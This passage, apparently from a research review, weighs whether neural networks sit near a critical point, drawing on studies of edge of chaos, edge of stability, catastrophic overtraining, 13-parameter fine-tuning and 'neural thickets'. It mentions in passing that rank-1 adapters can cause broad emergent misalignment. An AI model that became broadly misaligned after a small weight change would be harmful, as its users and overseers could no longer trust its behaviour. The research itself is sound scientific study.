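That finding fits poorly with the fragility hypothesis. All 80 classifiers have a positive λ₀, so moving toward the critical point makes them less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. If the same were true for small changes in their weights, the best classifiers would be the least fragile.

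For some architectures, TorchVision offers both the original weights and weights from an improved training recipe introduced in 2021, so Vock and Meisel could compare training methods with the architecture held fixed. The new recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.81 percentage points and lowered Σ by a median of 0.10 and Λ₀ by a median of 0.27. The change in Λ₀ varied widely between models, with an interquartile range of 17.7.

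Another weakness of the comparison is that Λ₀ depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves Λ₀ without changing which class the network chooses. A training recipe that made networks' scores less extreme would therefore bring them closer to criticality by this measure, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

### Training networks toward the critical point

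To test cause and effect, Vock and Meisel added a criticality term to the training loss:

L = L_CE + α(λ_t − λ₀)².

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, λ_t is a target for the exponent, and α sets the strength of the added term. They trained small networks with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, using four common methods of setting the starting weights. Ordinary training consistently gave a positive λ₀. The added term held λ₀ near zero and improved accuracy for all four methods. When they varied the target from −0.2 to 0.2 and tried many values of α, networks did best with λ₀ at zero and a moderate α.

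In a longer experiment, Vock and Meisel trained networks on 2,000 tasks in succession, each of which required distinguishing two classes of photograph. Under ordinary training, λ₀ rose far into the chaotic phase and the networks became worse at learning new tasks. The criticality term prevented both changes, as did an existing method that resets rarely used units. When they plotted accuracy against λ₀, results from both methods fell on a single curve.

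This experiment is the closest their work comes to fine-tuning. It suggests that repeated training on narrow tasks can make a network more sensitive to its inputs. But it measured how well the networks learned each new task, not how their answers on unrelated inputs changed.

Networks can also fail on the ordered side. Vock and Meisel trained an image generator on digits, then trained each later generation on images from the one before. The exponent fell to about zero by generations 15 to 25 and then dropped abruptly below it. At that point the images lost their variety, and a classifier trained to read them was 10% accurate, no better than guessing. When training included the criticality term, the classifier's accuracy after 40 generations was 94.7%.

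A 2026 follow-up by Vock and Meisel was less favourable to criticality. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on the same handwritten digits, and gradient descent again pushed λ₀ steadily upward. They countered this with a local rule that weakens the incoming connections of units whose activity varies a lot between inputs and strengthens those of units whose activity varies little. On its own, the rule brought networks to σ = 1 and λ₀ = 0 from a wide range of starting connection strengths. Combined with gradient descent, it kept them near the critical point but lowered their accuracy, and a stronger rule lowered it more. The most accurate networks were those trained without the rule, which drifted into the chaotic phase.

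Vock and Meisel attribute the loss of accuracy to the two kinds of update tending to move the weights in slightly opposed directions. How a network reaches the critical point evidently matters as much as whether it does. The earlier improvement may therefore be partly due to the particular penalty, which limits how much any small change in the input can change the output.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, used a different definition of the edge. Their classifier had one hidden layer of 784 tanh units and learned to recognise items of clothing. They defined its phase by what would happen if the hidden layer's output were repeatedly fed back into it, which the classifier never does in use. The network started in the ordered phase and moved toward chaos as the variance of its weights grew. Its test loss was lowest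 near the boundary between the two phases. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept the network near this boundary and gave the highest accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their test measures only the weights, whereas the input–output Jacobian changes with the input. Their result therefore concerns a different edge of chaos from the results of Vock and Meisel. The lowest test loss might also mark the point where ordinary overfitting begins, since weights keep growing as a network starts to memorise its training examples.

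### Language models

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured exponents in two small models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies saved throughout training. It treated each layer as a map acting on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A layer's exponent is the logarithm of its largest singular value minus the logarithm of the factor by which the residual stream grows. The exponent for the whole stack of layers, λ₀, does not subtract this growth.

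Farid also calculated a coherence κ, which is the logarithm of the whole-stack stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms for the separate layers. It equals 1 when the direction that one layer stretches most feeds into the direction that the next layer stretches most. From the start of training to the end, the averages changed as follows:

| Model | Mean layer exponent | Whole-stack exponent | Coherence κ |
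|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 6 layers | 0.75 to 2.32 | 0.87 to about 1.1 | 0.67 to 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers | 0.59 to 2.17 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.22 |

The individual layers became far more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole stack did not rise to match. Suppose a layer doubles changes in one direction and halves them in another. If the next layer does the same, a change in the first direction grows fourfold. If the next layer instead halves changes in the first direction and doubles them in the second, both changes return to their original size. In the trained 70M model, the six layers together stretched changes in the most sensitive direction about a thousandfold. If the layers' most stretched directions had lined up, the factor would have been on the order of a hundred million.

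Much of the thousandfold stretch also reflects growth of the residual stream. Farid's averages imply that, relative to the size of the signal, the 70M model stretched the most sensitive direction about sevenfold before training and four- to eightfold afterwards. By this measure, training left the whole model's sensitivity roughly unchanged. The whole-stack exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the layer exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint.

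The measurements cover only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, in models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, and Farid leaves open whether the pattern holds in larger models. The measurements do show that measuring single layers could greatly overstate how sensitive a whole model is.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, studied the 40-layer model Qwen2-14B. They changed one coordinate of one token's activations and checked which coordinates in the next layer changed by more than that amount. Few coordinates did in early layers and many did in later ones. They concluded that early layers contract differences and later layers expand them.

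They illustrate this with a single short prompt, "Cats are animals". Judging each coordinate separately can also mislead. The model represents a token with 5,120 coordinates. If a change spreads evenly over all of them and is a fiftieth of its original size in each, every coordinate counts as contracting, even though the total change has grown by 43%.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found almost the reverse in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and similar results in a 3.8-billion-parameter one. Small changes to the numbers representing one token grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Attention and the feed-forward blocks amplified changes in their most sensitive directions at every layer. Normalisation counteracted this by removing any change along the signal's direction and scaling down the rest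 as the signal grew.

In the middle layers, the change's size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 is exact proportionality. Nothing in this range resembles the disproportionate response of a magnet at its critical temperature.

Sudden jumps did appear when the model generated text. At first, the original and altered runs chose identical tokens, and the difference between their hidden states could even shrink. Eventually that difference led the model to choose a different token, and the two texts then diverged quickly. Jaca and colleagues describe this as a signature of chaos, but report that the exponential growth curve used to estimate a Lyapunov exponent generally fitted poorly. Their model always picked the highest-scoring token, so a gradual change in scores could have produced the jumps.

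*PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* makes the stronger claim that its models reason at self-organised criticality. This means that a system's own dynamics bring it to the critical point, as when falling grains keep a sandpile at the slope where avalanches begin. The models have 110 million parameters and use a non-standard form of attention. The order parameter is how much certain internal matrices vary between repeated runs, and models with values near zero scored higher on benchmarks.

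In those models the matrices barely changed between inputs, which is a sign of stability rather than fragility. Whether a model counted as near-critical also depended on the maximum learning rate and how gradually training raised the rate to that maximum. The experimenter chose both, so the models did not reach the critical point on their own.

### Avalanches and power laws

Neuroscientists often look for criticality in avalanches, bursts of activity with silence before and after. At a critical point, avalanches have no typical size. The probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^(−τ_s), that of a duration D falls as D^(−τ_d), and the average size for a given duration grows as D^γ. Each of these power laws is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Theory also links the exponents:

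γ = (τ_d − 1) / (τ_s − 1).

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* applies these tests to random tanh networks 3,000 layers deep. In these networks, an avalanche's duration is the number of layers over which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input. The estimated exponents imply a γ of about 1.58, and the measured value was about 1.53. This agreement is better evidence than the straight lines, because the researchers chose the weight variance at each width to make the lines as straight as possible. However, the researchers call the networks quasi-critical because inputs drive them so strongly, and high susceptibility predicted successful learning better than nearness to the critical point did.

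Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for avalanches in LSTMs trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a text word by word while updating an internal memory. Ren and Feng counted a unit as active when its value was far enough from its average, and defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of steps with at least one active unit. Their branching parameter is the average number of units that each active unit activates at the next step.

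In the smallest networks, with 8 memory units, the branching parameter rose to about 0.9 during training, and avalanche sizes roughly followed a power law. Larger networks, with up to 128 units, had lower branching parameters and stayed subcritical, and their avalanche sizes generally departed from a power law. Most networks of all sizes still reached about 87% accuracy, so good performance on this task did not require criticality. LSTMs this small are poor models of a modern transformer, but the trend counts against the idea that larger and more successful networks are generally closer to the critical point.

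Ren and Feng also show why a power law alone does not establish criticality. The measured exponent changed substantially with the threshold for calling a unit active. A mixture of subcritical processes can also produce a power law. Suppose each review produces avalanches with its own branching parameter, always below 1. Within any one review, avalanches larger than some typical size are rare, but that size varies between reviews. If some reviews have a branching parameter close to 1, the combined distribution can look like a power law over a wide range.

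Genuine avalanche criticality doesn't have to occur at the edge of chaos either. *Is cortical criticality unique?* (2016) found that the two can occur at different points in a simulated network of spiking neurons. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) suggests an explanation. Avalanches of all sizes appear when one pattern of overall activity is about to become unstable while the others remain stable, whereas at the edge of chaos many patterns are close to instability together. A network can meet either condition alone or both at once.

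### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights

All these measurements follow changes in inputs or activations. If instead the weights of layer l change by a small amount δW, and a^(l−1) is the activation entering that layer, the output moves by approximately

δf ≈ J_(l→out) δW a^(l−1),

where J_(l→out) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the signal that the layer's weights produce. A change in the input has to pass through every layer. A change in the weights of layer l passes only through the later layers, and its effect also depends on the size of the activation that reaches it.

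Two networks can therefore be equally sensitive to their inputs but respond very differently to changes in their weights. For example, suppose a network has one unit per layer and multiplies its input by two weights. If the weights are both 1, or are 10 and 0.1, a change in the input reaches the output at its original size, so λ₀ is zero in both cases. But adding 0.01 to each weight increases the output by 2% in the first case and by 10% in the second.

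Evidence from disturbing the activations is also inconclusive. Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of activations to zero at every layer of Qwen2-14B, and its accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They take this as further evidence of chaos. But the test changes many values at 40 successive layers, so it doesn't show that a small change to the weights would have a comparable effect.

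The lack of alignment in Pythia also makes the effect of editing a middle layer harder to predict. A whole-stack exponent describes changes that enter at the bottom of the network, but an edit to a middle layer might create a change along a direction that the remaining layers stretch strongly, or along one that they shrink. Farid lists as an open question whether the coherence κ predicts how robust a model is or how well edits to it work.

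## Does training make a model's weights more sensitive to change?

Researchers can measure a network's sensitivity directly by changing its weights and recording the loss. In several language models, this sensitivity grows during pretraining, which supports premise 2. It is less clear whether this growth is related to a critical point. Training brings many networks to a boundary called the edge of stability, but the position of that boundary depends on the optimiser's step size.

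Near a minimum of the loss L, a small change Δ to the weights raises the loss by about

½ Δᵀ H Δ,

where H is the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them, λ, is the sharpness.

### Where the limit of 2/η comes from

For a loss with a single weight, L = ½ax², the gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηa)x. The distance to the minimum at x = 0 shrinks if ηa is below 2, but if ηa is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of H, so stability requires λ < 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the error in the sharper direction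 by −0.8 at each step and converges, while a step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2 and diverges.

Because the loss of a neural network is not quadratic, its curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples. They found that it tends to keep raising the sharpness while the sharpness is below the limit, which they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when they used steps small enough to keep it below the limit. Steps that small are impractical, because the classifier would have needed at least 16,622 of them, whereas it trained in 329 steps at a step size of 0.16.

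At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rises to 200 and then stays there or slightly above. The loss goes up on some steps but keeps falling over longer periods. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness began rising at once and stopped at the new limit of 300.

Classical theory predicts that training should diverge once the sharpness passes the limit. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, summarise the usual explanation of why it doesn't, which Damian and colleagues proposed. Above the limit, the weights start to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, to a distance x on either side. Averaged over one swing, the gradient is approximately

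∇L + ½x²∇λ.

Gradient descent then lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and wider swings strengthen this effect. Once the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings die down and progressive sharpening resumes.

This cycle explains how training stays near the limit, but not why it gets there from so many starting points. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives an identity that helps. If d_k is the k-th step and r_k is a weighted average of the curvature along it, then

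Σ ‖d_k‖² (2/η − r_k) = 2(L_start − L_end).

How far the loss can fall limits the right-hand side, so if the weights keep moving, the curvature along their steps has to average close to 2/η. This curvature can differ from the sharpness. In a small transformer, Farid found several Hessian eigenvalues 5–14% above 2/η while the curvature along the step equalled 2/η.

Litman's identity does not show what changes inside the network. Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, trained hundreds of six-layer networks with a method that approximates infinitely small steps. They attribute progressive sharpening to the Jacobians that relate one layer's signals to the next. The directions these Jacobians stretch most became aligned, so a small change near the input could cause a large change in the output. This directly links sharpness to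 the signal propagation behind the edge of chaos. This link may not hold for language models, because the layers in Farid's Pythia models became less aligned during training.

### What sharpness means for a finished model

At a sharpness of 200, moving the weights a distance of 0.1 along the sharpest direction raises the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1. For a language model, that would multiply the perplexity by 2.7. A step of the same length in a random direction raises the loss on average by

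½ × 0.1² × tr(H)/N,

where N is the number of weights and tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. Suppose that a model with a billion weights has a hundred directions as sharp as the sharpest and is flat in all others. The random step then raises its loss by only 0.0000001.

Adding noise to every weight moves the model much farther. If each of the billion weights moves by 0.001 in a random direction, the total distance is about 32 and the loss rises by about 0.01. The increase in loss from noise depends on the sum of the curvatures across all directions, whereas the increase from a fine-tune depends on the curvature in the direction it moves the weights.

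The effect of an edit changes smoothly across the stability limit. With a step size of 0.01, training is stable at a sharpness of 190 and unstable at 210, but moving the finished weights by 0.1 along the sharpest direction raises the loss by 0.95 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. Recovery time, however, diverges at the limit. As ηλ, the step size times the sharpness, approaches 2, a disturbance along the sharpest direction takes longer to die out, about 100 steps at ηλ = 1.99 and 1,000 at 1.999. This resembles the slow recovery of a physical system near its critical point, but it lasts only while the optimiser is running at that step size, and a finished model has no step size. The limit can also occur at any sharpness, depending on the step size. A network trained at a step size of 0.001 reaches it at a sharpness of 2,000 and is then ten times as sensitive as one that reached it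 at 200.

Sharpness also describes the loss on a particular dataset, so it may not reflect what happens on other inputs. For a squared-error loss, H is close to the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the training examples, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. As Cohen and colleagues note, this average has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel on those examples. In the example above, the step of 0.1 along the sharpest direction v typically moves the outputs on training examples by about 1.4. On a new input x, the same step moves the output by 0.1 J(x)v, which could be large or zero.

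Even within the training data, the sharpest direction can depend mostly on a few examples. Kwag and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 small photographs. When it reached the edge of stability, they continued training one copy at the same step size and another at half that size. The copy that stayed at the edge learned mislabelled and highly atypical images faster than the other copy, and typical images more slowly. It learned the atypical images faster only if they differed from the rest in a shared direction, and the trade-off was weaker in tasks with more classes.

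In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on data in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They computed a training step from a mixture of mathematics and web text, then lengthened the step until the loss on a chosen dataset began to rise. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times as sharp along this step as the loss on other tasks. The same change to the weights can disrupt the model far more on some inputs than on others, and a single sharpness value cannot show which inputs are most affected.

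### Adaptive optimisers and minibatches

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, Adam, averages the gradient over recent steps and divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the corresponding limit as

λ_max(P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)) = (2/η) (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

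where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors and β₁ controls the averaging. At β₁ = 0.9, a common setting, the right-hand side is 38/η. The limit applies to the rescaled Hessian on the left, so the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while training stays at Adam's edge. Sensitivity to an edit, which is not rescaled, can rise with it.

Language-model training also computes each step from a small random batch of text. Cohen and colleagues found that with such batches the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore tested stability by simulation. They took over 3,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint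 they replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation, compensated for its negative curvature, and ran the optimiser on the adjusted approximation at several learning rates (step sizes).

At many checkpoints, the simulated weights stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one. The edge of stability was therefore common, but it was absent when batches were small and disappeared once the learning rate had fallen far enough.

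The learning rate usually falls at the end of pretraining, so a finished language model may no longer be at the edge of stability, even though it is sharper than at any earlier point in training. Kalra and colleagues saw the rescaled sharpness of smaller transformers rise when the learning rate decayed. In OLMo-2 7B, estimated sharpness dropped early in the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a later stage of 50 billion more tokens.

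### Catastrophic overtraining

If sharpness grows throughout pretraining, the same change should harm later checkpoints more. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where this harm outweighed the benefits of further pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterward it was worse by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and by about 2% on general benchmarks. Its overall performance had dropped to the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this reversal catastrophic overtraining.

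The reversal depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to interpret images, its performance on images kept improving with longer pretraining, while some of its language scores fell. With the same methods, OLMo-7B showed no reversal up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen fewer tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's reversal began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the same number of tokens per parameter would be about 17 trillion for OLMo-7B.

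The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the weights at the start of training. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. They call this progressive sensitivity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the longer-trained models had lower perplexity before the noise, so the same rise in loss would have raised their perplexity by less. The measured trend therefore, if anything, understates the growth in sensitivity.

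With a fixed amount of noise added to the weights, perplexity first fell with longer pretraining because the underlying model was improving, then rose as increased sensitivity outweighed that improvement. With more noise, the rise began earlier in pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model sometimes helped, but perplexity on ordinary text still eventually got worse on four of six tasks.

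### How a linear network can become fragile

Springer and colleagues reproduce this behaviour in a network of two linear layers, W₁W₂, which learns to match a d × d matrix. The singular values of that matrix, σ₁ > σ₂ > …, represent the strengths of its features. The network starts from small weights and learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

Learning feature n lowers the loss by σ_n². It also makes the weights larger, and noise in one layer gets multiplied by the weights of the other. With Gaussian noise of variance γ² in every weight, this adds 2dγ²σ_n to the loss. In the idealised case, learning the feature therefore changes the noisy network's loss by

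(2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n.

For d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the noisy loss by 0.24, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so further learning raises the noisy loss.

Fine-tuning works similarly if the new task uses the same features with different strengths. A feature the network has not yet learned stays at zero. A learned feature moves from σ_n to its new strength τ_n, which adds (τ_n − σ_n)² to the pretraining loss. If fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength, this increase exceeds the σ_n² by which learning the feature reduced the loss. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delays the damage, but the network then fits the new task less well.

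This network can become more sensitive without a phase transition, because each new feature it learns adds a finite amount of sensitivity in proportion to the feature's strength. The network's largest singular value determines the Lyapunov exponent λ₀. This value stops changing once the network has learned the strongest feature, but the average stretch still rises. Sensitivity to weight noise can therefore keep growing while λ₀ stays the same.

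### Tokens or learning rate?

Later studies mostly find that sensitivity grows in language models but explain it differently. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again made models more sensitive to fine-tuning, and rounding their weights to 4 bits did much more damage after long pretraining. In models fine-tuned on code, the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction of fine-tuning also rose with the number of pretraining tokens.

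They also pretrained models with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. These models lost less of their original ability in fine-tuning than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. How much a model has learned therefore does not fully explain its fragility, although the linear network might suggest that it does.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the increased sensitivity to the falling learning rate. They measured how much Gaussian noise in the weights changed the predictions of five language models. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate followed by a final decay. Their sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase, which covered most of the training tokens, and rose sharply during the decay. In SmolLM3, the loss of abilities from fine-tuning also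 jumped at that point. This fits the edge of stability, since a smaller step size permits higher sharpness. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also supports their explanation.

Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer pretraining, so the final learning rate cannot be the whole cause. The two findings may be compatible, because Springer and colleagues stretched the same schedule over each run. A run of 128 billion tokens therefore included 32 times as many tokens at low learning rates as a run of 4 billion, which would give sharpness more time to grow toward the higher limit.

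The learning rate during fine-tuning matters too. Rofin and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data and found that those fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. Their explanation is geometric. A step of length α lowers the fine-tuning loss by about gα − ½hα², where g is the slope and h the curvature along the step, but it shifts the model's internal representations roughly in proportion to α. The shift per unit of improvement is then proportional to

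1 / (g − ½hα),

which grows with both step length and curvature. A step that reaches the lowest point along its direction, at α = g/h, causes twice as much shift per unit of improvement as a very short one. Here sharpness and learning rate have similar effects, and neither has to cross a threshold.

Some of the fragility also depends on how fine-tuning begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less degradation in overtrained OLMo-1B checkpoints when training moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, or kept mixing in pretraining text. The effect of longer pretraining also varies between networks. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that it made small vision models more stable under fine-tuning, but could make language models, including OLMo, less stable.

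### Criticality or finely tuned weights?

A defender of the criticality hypothesis could argue that progressive sensitivity shows the model nearing a critical point, where susceptibility rises. Alternatively, longer training, especially at low learning rates, may fit the weights more exactly, so that the same displacement degrades the model more. Both accounts predict growing sensitivity, but they predict different accompanying changes.

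If being near the edge of chaos explained the growing sensitivity to weight changes, measures of signal propagation should move toward their critical values as that sensitivity grows. The available measurements do not show this. In the Pythia models Farid studied, the whole-stack exponent settled early in training, whereas the sensitivity that Rofin and colleagues measured in other models was still rising at the end of training. In Vock and Meisel's small networks, λ₀ moved into the chaotic phase, so any extra sensitivity to weight changes would come from moving away from the critical point.

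The amount of damage from fine-tuning also gives little support to criticality. If fine-tuning carried a model across a transition, the damage should at some point grow faster than the local curvature predicts. Watts and colleagues found that the quadratic formula based on this curvature usually overestimated the damage. The overestimate was larger at higher fine-tuning learning rates and after longer pretraining, although a model near a transition should have shown more damage than predicted under these conditions.

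Finely tuned weights are therefore the simpler explanation, although no one has ruled out that signal propagation also contributes. One could test this directly by measuring λ₀ and the effect of weight noise at the same checkpoints, including those before and after a learning-rate decay.

Progressive sensitivity also concerns lost ability, which random noise can cause, whereas emergent misalignment involves consistent new behaviour. The second-order formula would apply to a loss that measured safe behaviour, but that loss would have its own Hessian, whose sharp directions may differ from those of the pretraining loss.

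## How small can an effective weight change be, and how far do its effects spread?

A change to a model's weights can be small in four senses. It can have few adjustable numbers, or it can have low rank, meaning that it alters what each matrix does along only a few directions. It can also have a small norm, which is the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new ones, or it can barely change the model's outputs. A change that is small in one sense may be large in another. For example, multiplying every weight by 1.5 takes one adjustable number but moves the weights by half the length of the original weight vector.

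Under premise 2 of the criticality hypothesis, a weight change with a small norm should cause a large change in the model's outputs. Reports of striking effects from tiny updates often give only the parameter count or the rank, not the norm, as with the rank-1 adapters that cause broad misalignment.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuned a model with 7.6 billion weights by adjusting only 13 numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W, which lists the directions that W stretches and the factor by which it stretches each one. It keeps the r most stretched directions (two in the main experiments) and changes the matrix to

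W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the chosen directions on the input side, the columns of U are the matching directions on the output side, and Σ holds the stretch factors. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which several weight matrices can share. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers with seven of these weight matrices in each, so each of the 13 numbers controls about 15 weight matrices.

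Together they shift nearly all of the roughly 6.5 billion entries in those matrices. If the sum in brackets were 0.1 times the identity matrix, the two largest stretch factors of every matrix would grow by 10%. The parameter count limits which changes training can make, but not how large they are. In the extreme case, a single parameter can reproduce any fine-tune. If D is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights θ, then θ + vD has one adjustable number, v, and equals the fine-tuned weights when v = 1.

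Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths problems and receives a reward for each correct final answer. Training 13 parameters this way raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on example solutions reached 83% with the same 13 parameters, and needed 100 to 1,000 times as many to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved, so the comparison does not show which method moved them further.

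The size of the gain also depends on how one scores the starting model. In a second series of experiments, with different training data, the original model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. Harder tests left more room for improvement, and the average score over six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

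Thirteen numbers at 16-bit precision occupy 26 bytes, far too little to hold a method for solving maths problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. A reward also carries at most one bit per attempt, whereas supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every word of the examples, relevant or not. Llama models gained less than Qwen from equally small updates, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining.

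Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give wider evidence in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that fine-tuning often brings out an ability the model already has. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA on 17 tasks and recorded how the internal signals changed for each input. They then split this change into its average over a task's inputs and a remainder specific to each input. The average made up 83% of the squared size of the change. Applying only the average kept 85% of the improvement, and applying only the remainder kept 61%, so either part can produce most of the improvement without the other. They also trained one constant vector per layer, which is added to the model's signals for every input. This gave a mean accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

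A short calculation shows why most inputs move the same way. A weight change ΔW adds ΔWz to the output of a matrix that receives the signal z. If μ is the average signal, then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, and it dominates when the signals have a lot in common. Even a LoRA with random weights moved a task's inputs in similar directions. The average cosine between each input's change and the shared direction was 0.84, compared with 0.91 after training (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Training determines what the shared direction is. The shared part of a trained LoRA had an average cosine of 0.64 with the separately trained constant vector, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

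Almost any weight change should therefore cause some spillover, with or without a critical point. Gröger and colleagues averaged over inputs from one task at a time, so the shared part may be smaller across unrelated subjects.

They also varied the strength of the constant vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. At 61% of the trained strength, about half of the effect remained. A magnet at its critical temperature would keep nearly all of its response if the applied field were reduced by the same proportion.

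### Random changes around pretrained weights

Random noise is a more direct test of general sensitivity, because nobody chooses its direction and, unlike rounding error, it doesn't depend on the weights. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The total distance the weights move grows with the square root of their number, so it was about 22 units in a model with 0.5 billion weights and 179 in one with 32 billion. The share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

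Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model lies in a "thicket" of specialists. Copies that gained on one task tended to lose on others, and the rankings of copies agreed less across seven tasks as model size increased. To use this variety, they made 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that scored best on 200 training questions, and had them vote on each new question. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6% without any gradient steps. Some of the gains were superficial. For a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving more problems.

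The trend with model size is the opposite of what we would expect if a thicket were the critical state that premise 2 describes, in which small random pushes lead to many different behaviours. If more capable models were closer to a critical point and therefore more fragile, the same noise should have harmed them more. But the largest model's weights moved eight times as far as the smallest model's, and it still kept its accuracy much more often.

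Gan and Isola also reproduced thickets in a small network that predicts simple curves. Adding noise to the weights produced a useful variety of predictions only after the network had trained on several kinds of curve. Before training, small noise hardly changed the predictions, even with He initialisation, which places ReLU networks at the edge of chaos. Being at the edge may have little effect in a network this small, but the variety clearly came from what the network had learned.

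Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains in language models but dispute the explanation. On Countdown, noise in a single layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct already recovered much of the improvement. They then left all the weights alone and added random numbers to the model's output scores:

ℓ_i = ℓ + σε_i.

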